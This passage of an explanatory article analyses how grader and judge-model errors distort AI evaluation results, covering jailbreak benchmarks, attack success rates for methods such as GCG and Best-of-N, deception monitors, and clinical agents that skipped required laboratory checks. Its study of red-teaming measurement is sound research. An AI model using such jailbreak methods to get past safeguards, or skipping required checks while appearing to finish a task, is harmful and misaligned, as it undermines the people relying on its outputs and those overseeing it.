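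The direction of the error can also change over time. If developers reduce a system's failure rate from 50% to 10%, the simulated judge's estimate is too low at first and too high later, so a 40-point improvement looks like 24 points.

### A floor above the published rates

The table assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay the same whatever the true rate is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. It tested eight open-weight models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A panel of judge models decided whether each response violated a written safety standard. The panel passed 16.4% of the responses that humans had labeled as violating and flagged 37.9% of those they had labeled as non-violating.

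These are shares of the violating and the non-violating responses, so they give $d$ and $f$ directly: $d$ is 0.836, $f$ is 0.379 and $J$ is 0.457. The crossing point is about 70%. A model with a true failure rate of 10% would have an observed rate of about 42%, because false alarms add 34 percentage points and missed violations remove less than 2. Maple and colleagues regard missed violations as the more dangerous mistake and tuned the panel to make few of them, which tends to produce more false alarms. That may be sensible for catching individual violations, but it inflates estimates of a low failure rate, since at 10% there are nine non-violating responses for every violating one.

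With these error rates, a model that never violated the standard would still have an observed rate of 37.9%. Yet the benchmark's published averages are all lower. The overall rate was 11.08% for plain harmful requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks, and averages by attack category ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%. For plain requests about violent crime, the rate was 1.56%, or 3 of 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models). A false-alarm rate of 37.9% would have produced about 73 flags there even if every response had been safe. Solving the equation for $\theta$ at the overall jailbreak rate gives a true failure rate of −42%, which is impossible.

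The 37.9% therefore cannot apply to the benchmark's responses as a whole. If the panel flags violations more often than non-violations, its false-alarm rate cannot exceed the observed rate. Ignoring random error, that false-alarm rate was at most about 19% on average under attack, 11% on plain requests and 1.6% on the plain requests about violent crime.

A likely reason is the share of plain refusals, which almost any judge marks correctly. If 90% of a model's safe responses are plain refusals that the panel never flags, and the panel flags 37.9% of the rest, its false-alarm rate for that model is 3.8%. Maple and colleagues measured the error rates on 859 responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models. If that set had a smaller share of plain refusals than the benchmark, it would give a higher false-alarm rate.

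Errors in the human labels could also contribute to the gap. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the responses and mostly agreed on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but a single reviewer labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues also used the 859 responses to choose the panel. Choosing a grader on the same data normally makes its error rates look too low, so this doesn't explain the gap.

They warn against reading the absolute rates as precise, and they mostly grade models relative to a reference system. The exception is the top grade, "Excellent", which requires an observed rate of at most 0.1%. Each model receives 264 plain requests, so a single flag would give it a rate of 0.4%. If the panel's false-alarm rate were 1% and its errors were independent, a model that never failed would have a 7% chance of reaching the top grade on those requests.

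### When failures are rare

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of outputs, and the grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. This grader is better than any real grader in the table. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 outputs that are not failures. The observed failure rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged outputs are failures.

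The grader would need a much lower false-alarm rate to bring the observed rate close to the true rate. Detecting all 100 failures would slightly raise the observed rate, to 1.10%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the observed rate would be almost twice the true rate. To overstate the true rate by no more than a tenth, the grader would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%. A 1% false-alarm rate would also hide most of any improvement. If developers halved the true failure rate, the observed rate would only fall from 1.09% to 1.04%.

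*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for teachers and students. Its evaluators are judge models that each check for one kind of failure, such as false claims or excessive praise. Over six months, they made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures, or 5.6%. A second judge model re-examined every flag and confirmed only 6% of them, or 0.34% of all evaluations. The true failure rate may be different, because the second judge can also make mistakes and it didn't check the unflagged outputs for failures that the evaluators missed.

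Changing the grader can also make it look as if the product has changed. When a vendor upgraded the judge model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator, the observed failure rate rose from 3% to 89% in a day. The team had to investigate to confirm that only the measurement had changed.

The team then recalibrated 21 evaluators. It chose a judge model for each and rewrote most of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive failures counted. For 16 of them, it also required several runs of the same judge to agree before the evaluator raised a flag. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures (0.6%). The recalibrated evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real failures (49%).

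Each of the 21 evaluators judged every case, giving about 52,000 verdicts, so the false-alarm rate fell from about 7.6% to just under 0.1%. Even then, half of the flags were false, because the evaluators found real failures about as rarely as they raised false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that a false-alarm rate of 1% is enough for false alarms to far outnumber the real failures in a mature product.

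The improvement is probably large, but its exact size is uncertain. The team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, and it tuned the evaluators on the same cases it used to measure them. The paper is also inconsistent about 20 of the later flags, which were for incomplete answers. They are false alarms in the text but confirmed failures in a table caption. The text fits the total of 43 confirmed failures better, because adding those 20 to the 30 confirmed flags for malformed or cut-off responses would give 50.

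Some of the reduction also comes from a narrower definition of failure. The evaluator for excessive praise used to flag a response with three inflated compliments in a short span. It now requires at least five, and they must visibly displace educational content. A response with four compliments may have stopped counting as a failure without any change in the judge's accuracy.

Stricter instructions and requiring unanimous verdicts can also lower the detection rate. To check for this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the recalibrated evaluators flagged all of them. But the team had removed borderline cases from that set, so the result does not show how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss. Those misses matter less to MagicSchool, which wants a short list of problems for its analysts, than they would to someone estimating a failure rate.

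Running the judge repeatedly removed fewer flags than one might expect. For three evaluators, the team first required three runs to agree, without changing the instructions, and the number of flags fell by about 40%. If a judge flagged 1% of good responses independently in each run, only one in a million good responses would be flagged all three times. Most of the flags remained, which suggests that the judges were largely repeating the same mistakes.

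### When the grader flags nothing

An evaluation without any flags still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the grader flags each output with probability $p$, the chance of no flags in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

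In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur calculates that an evaluation needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system that fails 1% of the time.

The limit of $3/n$ applies to the rate of flags. Because $p$ is at least $d\theta$, the limit on the true failure rate is

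$$\theta \le \frac{3}{dn}$$

If a grader flags none of 3,000 outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10% for a perfect grader and 0.17% for one that detects 60% of failures. Kaur's requirement of 299 prompts rises to 498 at a 60% detection rate and 598 at 50%. AdvBench, a benchmark with 520 harmful prompts, would be large enough at 60% but too small at 50%.

The bound does not require knowing the false-alarm rate, since false alarms would only make a result without flags less likely. Such a result is also evidence that false alarms are rare. If the grader flags none of 3,000 outputs, its false-alarm rate on those outputs is probably at most 0.1%. If a calibration sample had put that rate at 1%, the grader is behaving differently than it did during calibration.

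The detection rate is usually an estimate too, so a cautious calculation uses the lower end of its confidence interval. For MagicSchool's smallest set of severe failures, the grader flagged all 12, but the 95% interval extends down to 73.5%. With that value, the upper limit on the failure rate from 3,000 outputs without flags is 0.14%. Small calibration samples make it even harder to show that false alarms are rare. Showing that a grader's false-alarm rate is below 0.02%, as the example with rare failures required, would take about 15,000 non-failures with trusted labels, none of them flagged.

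Kaur notes that the failure rate depends on the scoring rule, and that a stricter judge raises the rate and so makes a result with no flags more informative. But the result is more informative only if the stricter judge is also better at telling failures from non-failures. Kaur also shows that a test provides no evidence about whether a model is safe if safe and unsafe models produce harmful results on it equally often.

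A more serious problem is that $d$ averages over different kinds of failure. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested graders on clinical AI agents' runs that contained deliberately inserted errors. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the errors but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. If real failures had the same mix as the inserted ones, 3,000 runs without a flag would put an upper limit of 0.11% on the overall failure rate. But the detection rate for skipped checks is close to zero, so no number of extra runs would give a useful limit on how often they happen.

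Agents also skipped checks in unmodified runs. Of 587 such runs that the benchmark grader had accepted, a rule-based checker flagged 9 (1.5%) in which the agent correctly placed no order but had not retrieved the laboratory result it needed to justify this. The checker alone detected 71% of the inserted errors, and a majority vote of judge models detected 87%. Together they detected 97%. Combining graders that miss different errors can therefore tighten the bound in a way that adding runs cannot.

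### Estimating failures too rare to count

Developers often measure rare failures by generating many outputs and counting how many a grader flags. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 prompts. A false-alarm rate of 0.17% would produce that many flags even if no response were deceptive. The paper also cites a study that found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs, which limits the model's misgrading rate to 0.11% if the grader checking those runs is perfect.

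Their own method, ALE, avoids most of the counting. It applies to a model that developers have fine-tuned to fail less often. Fine-tuning changes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). ALE reverses this change and continues in the opposite direction until failures become common. It then labels about 1,000 outputs from one of these amplified settings and extrapolates back to the original model:

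$$\log \hat P_{\text{original}} = \log \hat P_{\text{amplified}} - k\,\hat s$$

Here $\hat P$ is the estimated failure rate, $k$ is the distance between the two settings, and $\hat s$ is the slope of the log failure rate. The slope is how quickly the log-probability of a failing output rises with amplification, averaged over the failing outputs, so one labelled batch provides both the rate and the slope. In one example, a model is supposed to compare two secret codes without revealing information through its running time. At the chosen setting, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

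Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some of them below one in 10,000. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the count. All the tests used short pieces of code from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B.

ALE defines failure by the judge's labels. The direct counts use the same definition, so their agreement with ALE's estimates shows that ALE can predict how often the judge flags the original model, which may differ from how often the model fails. The difference is probably small in the secret codes example, where a parser looks for a plain comparison. A language model judge could introduce much larger errors.

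If the judge detects 60% of failures at every setting and raises no false alarms, ALE's estimate is 40% too low. Suppose instead that the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% at every setting, and that the true failure rate falls in a straight line on a log scale from 12% in the amplified model to 0.0012% in the original. Direct counting on the original model would give about 1%, more than 800 times the true rate. ALE would give about 0.0026%, roughly twice the true rate. False alarms make up only a small share of the flags where failures are common, so they flatten the slope only slightly.

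Amplification can therefore avoid most of the floor that false alarms create, but the calculation depends on the judge having the same error rates at every setting. The amplified model may fail in different ways from the original, so a judge that is accurate on one model's failures could miss many of the other's. For 2 of the 12 rates that Reichherzer and colleagues estimated on longer pieces of code, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures.

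### One flag in many attempts

For attacks such as Best-of-N, which count as successful after a single flagged reply, a system that never fails has the following chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ independent attempts:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

For a false-alarm rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the floor is 63% for requests, compared with 1% for individual replies. The next table uses the grader from the rare-failure example, which has a detection rate of 90%, and a system that fails on 0.1% of attempts.

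| Attempts per request | Requests with a real failure | Requests flagged if the system never failed | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More attempts reveal more real failures, but false alarms accumulate much faster. At 1,000 attempts, the grader flags nearly every request, whether or not the system is safe.

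The formula assumes that false alarms are independent and equally likely for every request. If they all came from 1% of requests, whose replies the grader always flagged, the share of falsely flagged requests would stay at 1% for any number of attempts. Real graders probably fall between these two cases. When the false-alarm rate varies between requests but attempts at the same request are independent, the formula overestimates this share. MagicSchool's experience with repeated runs suggests that errors cluster, although those runs regraded the same reply, while these attacks generate new ones.

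Evaluators can lower the failure rate that false alarms alone produce by requiring more than one flag, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request. With 100 independent attempts and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a safe system gets at least two flags on 26% of requests and at least five on 0.3%. The stricter rule also discards real failures that occur only once or twice in 100 attempts, which may be the ones a determined attacker is looking for.

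On capability tests that allow several attempts per task, missed failures accumulate. Suppose a system gets ten attempts at each task and needs to pass only once, and the tests accept 5% of incorrect solutions. If these errors are independent, the system will pass about 40% of the tasks it can never solve.

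## Can grader bias reverse a comparison between two systems?

Grader bias can make the better of two systems look worse if the grader's detection rate or false-alarm rate differs between them. Evaluators who accept that their grader is biased often argue that the bias cancels when they subtract one failure rate from the other, because the same grader marked both systems. This argument works if the grader has the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate on both systems, but even then it protects only some comparisons.

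### What survives a shared bias

Call the systems A and B. When the grader's error rates are the same for both, each observed failure rate is $f + J\theta$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$p_A - p_B = J(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The false-alarm rate cancels out of the difference between the observed failure rates. As long as $J$ is positive, the system with the higher true failure rate also has the higher observed rate, apart from random error, so this bias does not change the ranking of any number of systems. It does shrink the differences between them when $J$ is below 1. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge with a $J$ of 0.85, which makes every measured difference 15% too small.

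With the published error rates of the MLCommons jailbreak panel ($d = 0.836$, $f = 0.379$), true failure rates of 20% and 10% would appear as 47.0% and 42.5%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 4.6. A perfect grader would need about 200 outputs per system for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, while this panel would need about 1,850. An evaluator using this panel with a few hundred outputs per system would probably report no significant difference, even though one system fails twice as often as the other.

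Grader bias distorts ratios more, because the false-alarm rate stays in both the numerator and the denominator. The true ratio here is 2, but the observed ratio is 1.11. If these were two versions of one system, its developers would have halved the failure rate but measured a reduction of about 10%.

### Grading against a reference system

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking association MLCommons, grades a system by dividing its observed violation rate by that of a reference (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). A ratio of at most 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

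MLCommons designed the benchmark's grader to let few violations through, at the cost of many false alarms, so it probably overstates violation rates. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. To see when this is true, write out the ratio for a grader with the same error rates on both:

$$\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{f + J\theta}{f + J\theta_{\text{ref}}}$$

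If $f$ is zero, this equals $\theta/\theta_{\text{ref}}$ whatever the detection rate is, so the effect of missed violations cancels out. But this grader's errors are mostly false alarms, which pull every ratio towards 1.

A grader's false alarms pull the ratio between a system's measured violation rate and the reference's toward 1. Suppose the reference has a true violation rate of 2% and the grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A system with half the reference's true rate gets a measured ratio of 0.68 instead of 0.5, so it is rated "Good" instead of "Very Good". A system with three times the reference's true rate gets 2.3 instead of 3, so it is rated "Fair" instead of "Poor". At a false-alarm rate of 2%, even a system that never violated the standard would have a ratio of 0.53 and could not be rated above "Good".

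The later jailbreak benchmark also grades mostly against a reference. If its panel's published error rates applied throughout, a reference with a true violation rate of 10% would have an observed rate of 42.5%. A system that violated the standard every time would have a ratio of 1.97 instead of 10, which is "Fair" by version 1.0's cut-offs. The panel's false-alarm rate on that benchmark must have been lower than the published 37.9%, so the ratio is compressed less than this in practice. The argument for a shared bias is safe only if the false-alarm rate is small compared with the true violation rates of both the system and the reference.

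The comparison also requires the grader's error rates to be the same for the system and the reference, which is doubtful. The reference consists of small open models, while some of the graded systems run behind a company's interface with extra safeguards, and their safe responses may look different. Suppose the grader from the earlier example, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on the reference, assesses a system with the same true violation rate as the reference, 2%, but the system gives careful explanations where the reference refuses outright. If the grader wrongly flags enough of those explanations to raise its false-alarm rate on the system to 3%, the ratio is 1.7 and the grade is "Fair", although the two are equally safe. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that grader error can make a result's error band span several grades.

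### When the error rates differ

Statisticians call it *differential error* when a grader's error rates differ between the things being compared. Suppose that the grader's detection rate is higher on system B than on system A by $\Delta d$, and its false-alarm rate is higher by $\Delta f$. Either number can be negative. System B's observed rate is

$$p_B = (d_A + \Delta d)\,\theta_B + (f_A + \Delta f)(1-\theta_B)$$

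Subtracting $p_A = d_A\theta_A + f_A(1-\theta_A)$ and collecting terms gives

$$p_B - p_A = J_A(\theta_B - \theta_A) + \underbrace{\Delta d\,\theta_B + \Delta f\,(1-\theta_B)}_{\text{differential bias}}$$

Schultzberg's paper states this result for pass rates as Theorem A.6. The first term is the true difference, shrunk by $J$ as before. The second term does not depend on the true difference, so it can be large even when the systems are equally good. If B is truly better, the first term is negative, and the observed difference has the wrong sign whenever the second term is positive and larger in magnitude than the first.

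In Schultzberg's example, an update to a system lowers its true failure rate from 37% to 35%. On the old version, the judge detects 95% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of good outputs. On the new version, it still detects 95% of failures but raises false alarms on 13% of good outputs, because it is slightly less likely to recognise a good answer in the new style. With unchanged error rates, the true gain of 2 points would have been measured as 1.7. But the 3-point increase in false alarms applies to the 65% of outputs that are good, which adds 1.95 points to the observed failure rate. The observed rate therefore rises from 41.45% to 41.7%, so a real improvement looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

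This judge grades 92% of the old version's outputs correctly and 90% of the new version's, which would not look alarming in a validation report.

A larger sample does not remove grader bias. Schultzberg also considers a new version whose true pass rate is 1.6 percentage points above the control's 60%, with the same judge and 1,000 tasks for each version. The new version appears worse than the control in 58% of evaluations. The next table extends the calculation to larger samples, using a normal approximation and treating the two sets of tasks as independent.

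| Tasks per version | Wrong sign, same error rates on both | Wrong sign, 3 points more false alarms on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 75% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% | 99% |

With differential error, the new version is expected to score about half a point lower than the old one. At 1,000 tasks, random error hides this difference often enough that the evaluation picks the better version only slightly less often than a coin toss would. At 100,000 tasks, the new version almost always scores lower.

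When failures are rare, almost all outputs are good, so a difference in false-alarm rates changes the observed gap between the systems by nearly its full size, while a difference in detection rates hardly matters. Suppose the chatbot's developers halve its true failure rate from 2% to 1%, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 1 point higher on the new replies, perhaps because they are longer. The observed failure rate goes from 3.0% to 3.1%. A detection rate 10 points higher on the new replies would have added only 0.1 points to the observed rate.

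Schultzberg suggests that replacing a system's underlying model might alter the judge's error rates when a small change to the prompt would not. One known mechanism is self-preference, the tendency of language models to rate their own outputs more highly. A team that uses one judge to compare many product changes could therefore draw the wrong conclusions about its model changes even if it is right about its prompt changes.

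### A reversal on MMLU-Pro

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Because MMLU-Pro has an answer key, the true failure rates are known. A third of the questions served as the calibration sample and the rest as the test set.

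The table gives the results for biology and mathematics. "Lead" means how many points lower Gemma 3's failure rate is than Qwen 2.5's, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3 | $J$ on Qwen 2.5 | True lead | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
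| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better by almost 5 points, but both judges put it more than 11 points behind. Neither interval comes near zero. An evaluator with only the judges' verdicts would have reported a large, statistically significant difference in the wrong direction, and the second judge would have seemed to confirm it.

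Most of the reversal comes from false alarms, where the judge rejects a correct answer. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B rejected 25% of Gemma 3's and 2.5% of Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, so an evaluator who assumed self-preference would have guessed the direction of its bias wrong.

Part of this gap may come from how failure was defined. The judges assessed reasoning, while the answer key covers only the final letter, and a model can reach the correct letter through reasoning that does not justify it. If Gemma 3 did this more often than Qwen, some of the judges' "false alarms" were reasonable verdicts on the reasoning rather than the answer. The comparison would still be wrong as a comparison of accuracy.

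Dividing the observed difference by $J$ undoes the shrinkage if the grader has the same error rates on both systems, but it enlarges the error if the rates differ. The paper reports the result of this correction using error rates measured on Qwen's answers alone, as an evaluator might do if Qwen were the existing system and Gemma 3 a new one whose answers had no labels. With Mistral Large as the grader, the correction moved the difference (Gemma 3 minus Qwen) from −12.7 points to −33.0, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4.

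The problem is at least detectable in biology, where $J$ is clearly lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen. In mathematics, the models were practically tied, but both judges put Gemma 3 significantly behind, even though the intervals for the difference in $J$ include zero for both judges. Comparing $J$ is a weak check because $J$ combines two error rates, one of which is estimated from the relatively few wrong answers. Mistral Large's false-alarm rate on its own did differ clearly between the models, at 11% on Gemma 3 and 5% on Qwen, a difference of 6 points with an interval from about 2 to 10.

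The paper also reports results for engineering and law, where the bias differed from that in biology. In engineering, Mistral Large inflated Gemma 3's true lead of 1.2 points to 9.3, although it had favoured Qwen in biology. In law, it put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6, because it overrated both models by about the same amount. It accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers when 33% were correct, and 70% of Qwen's when 31% were correct. The paper attributes the accurate comparison to luck. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a judge's preference between two models on one subject and assume it holds on another. These results cover only two small models and two judges, so they do not show how often comparisons reverse in general.

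### Comparing attack success rates

Safety researchers often compare attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons do not support such claims. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. In their account, a comparison is meaningful when the two probabilities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the measured rates are valid estimates of them (*measurement validity*).

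Even with a perfect grader, a comparison can lack conceptual coherence, meaning that the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG, which appends a specially constructed string to the request, succeeded on 31%. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG sampled only one. If a model complied with a request in 1% of replies, at least one of 392 replies would comply 98% of the time. Correcting for grader error would therefore not make the two rates comparable.

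To see how much repetition alone can achieve, they took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies per request at a high temperature, which makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success on 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new attack that gets 50 attempts should at least have to beat 50 attempts without a jailbreak.

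The requests can also make the measurement less valid. Some of the same 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The earlier comparison had reported especially high success rates for requests about political activities as evidence that models break OpenAI's rules on that topic. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules for one, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two.

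Differential error, in which a judge's error rates differ between systems, can make equally vulnerable systems look different. In one constructed example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge is therefore 14 points more likely to flag the second system's outputs, whether or not the attack succeeded. Neither accuracy nor $J$ (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) reveals this difference, since $J$ is 0.6 for both systems. Detection rates and false-alarm rates have to be compared separately across systems.

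This seems to have happened in earlier research. Two kinds of judge often misclassified one characteristic safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some attacks can cause the same problem by adding nonsense text to the request. The model may then produce confused replies that judges wrongly count as successes, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, false alarms changed Best-of-N's place in a real ranking of attacks, whereas the constructed example shows only what is possible.

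To make the rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down a threat model before testing. It should state what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the requests represent, and under what conditions the attacker operates, including access to the system and the way attempts are combined into a result. Researchers should then:

- choose quantities that match and that would support the claim if they were measured perfectly
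- check that complying with each request really would be a failure
- report the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack
- apply statistical corrections where those rates differ substantially

Researchers often cannot correct a comparison afterwards because they have not kept detailed enough records of individual attempts. The recommendations are demanding, but Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming exercises that only look for examples of bad behaviour, since a single genuine example proves that the behaviour can occur.

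### High agreement does not protect a comparison

Researchers commonly justify using an LLM judge by reporting its agreement with human labels, then run significance tests on its scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in cases where there was no true difference. The simulations covered nine common tests, with 2,046 scenarios per test and 200 repetitions per scenario. They varied the size of the judge's bias, its random noise, the sample size and the type of score. A sound test at the 5% level should produce a significant result in about 5% of such cases, but the rate was often far higher for tests on uncorrected judge scores.

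How agreement related to this risk depended on the type of score:

- **Ratings from 1 to 5.** For most agreement measures, the false-positive risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally describe as "almost perfect". It returned to the normal level only above 0.99.
- **Continuous scores.** The risk rose steadily with Pearson's correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones.
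- **Yes-or-no verdicts.** A higher Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Better agreement can bring more false positives, likely because agreement measures respond strongly to random noise, and noise in a judge's scores hides its bias. When the noise shrinks, a small consistent difference in how the judge scores two systems becomes statistically significant. Pearson's correlation also ignores any constant amount that a judge adds to every score.

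The judge from Schultzberg's example shows the effect with yes-or-no verdicts. If both versions of the product had a true failure rate of 35% and the judge's false-alarm rates still differed by 3 points, its kappa across both versions would be about 0.80. A standard test would find a significant difference between the versions in about 14% of evaluations with 1,000 outputs per version, and in about 80% with 10,000.

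Arawjo concludes that researchers should never rely on tests of uncorrected judge scores alone. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is stricter than necessary. If two systems have the same true failure rate and the grader has the same error rates on both, their observed failure rates also match, and the usual test has the right false-positive rate. But a single agreement score calculated across all systems cannot show whether the grader's error rates are the same on each. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers combined several judges, used a held-out validation set and had two people score a random subset. The combined judge reached "substantial agreement" with the human raters but still produced a highly significant difference where none existed. The simulations deliberately combined several biases, so they do not estimate how many published findings are false.

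## Can the bias be measured and corrected?

Evaluators can estimate a grader's bias and remove most of it if they have trusted labels for some outputs and the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on those outputs as on the rest. The corrected estimate is usually much less precise than the raw one. When failures are rare, it can be less precise than a count of failures among the trusted labels.

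### Inverting the equation

The observed failure rate is $p = f + (d-f)\theta$. Solving for $\theta$ and putting in estimates gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat d - \hat f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss cases and raise false alarms. Subtracting $\hat f$ removes the rate that false alarms would produce even if there were no real failures, and dividing by the separation $J$ undoes the shrinkage.

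Suppose a judge flags 160 of 2,000 outputs, or 8%. In a calibration sample, it flagged 45 of 50 real failures and 10 of 200 non-failures, so its true-positive rate $d$ is 0.90, its false-positive rate $f$ is 0.05, and $J = d - f$ is 0.85. The corrected failure rate is $(0.08 - 0.05)/0.85$, or 3.5%, which implies that about 60% of the flags were false alarms.

All three inputs come from finite samples, so each adds uncertainty. If $\hat p$ is one point too high, the corrected rate is $1/J$ points too high. If $\hat f$ is one point too high, the corrected rate is $(1-\theta)/J$ points too low, and for $\hat d$ the figure is $\theta/J$. Squaring these effects and multiplying each by the sampling variance of its input gives the approximate variance:

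$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of true non-failures and true failures in the calibration sample. The example works out as follows.

| Input | Its standard error (points) | Effect of a 1-point error (points) | Contribution to the standard error (points) | Share of the variance |
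|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, $\hat p$ | 0.61 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 14% |
| False-alarm rate, $\hat f$ | 1.54 | 1.13 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Detection rate, $\hat d$ | 4.24 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 1% |

Together these give a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 points for the raw rate. The raw 95% interval runs from 6.8% to 9.2% and does not contain the corrected value. The corrected interval runs from just below zero to 7.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends a version of this interval with small adjustments for limited samples, which gives 0% to 7.0% here. The data are therefore consistent with a failure rate near zero, although the judge flagged 160 outputs.

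Grading ten times as many outputs with the judge would reduce the standard error only from 1.9 to 1.8 points. Labelling 2,000 non-failures instead of 200 would reduce it to 0.9. The detection rate $d$ is the least certain input, but its uncertainty has little effect on the estimate because $d$ applies only to the 3.5% of outputs that are failures.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. The same paper tested it on its simulated judge ($d$ = 70%, $f$ = 10%), using 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration labels. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at each of the 21 rates tested. The raw interval almost never contained it at all but a few of those rates.

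Evaluators can also choose how to divide the labels. For a fairly accurate judge, the paper derives a ratio that roughly minimises the length of the interval:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-d}}$$

In the example, this means about eight non-failures for every failure. Dividing the 250 labels that way lowers the standard error only from 1.90 to 1.82 points, so the total number of labels matters more than how evaluators divide them.

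### When a plain count is better

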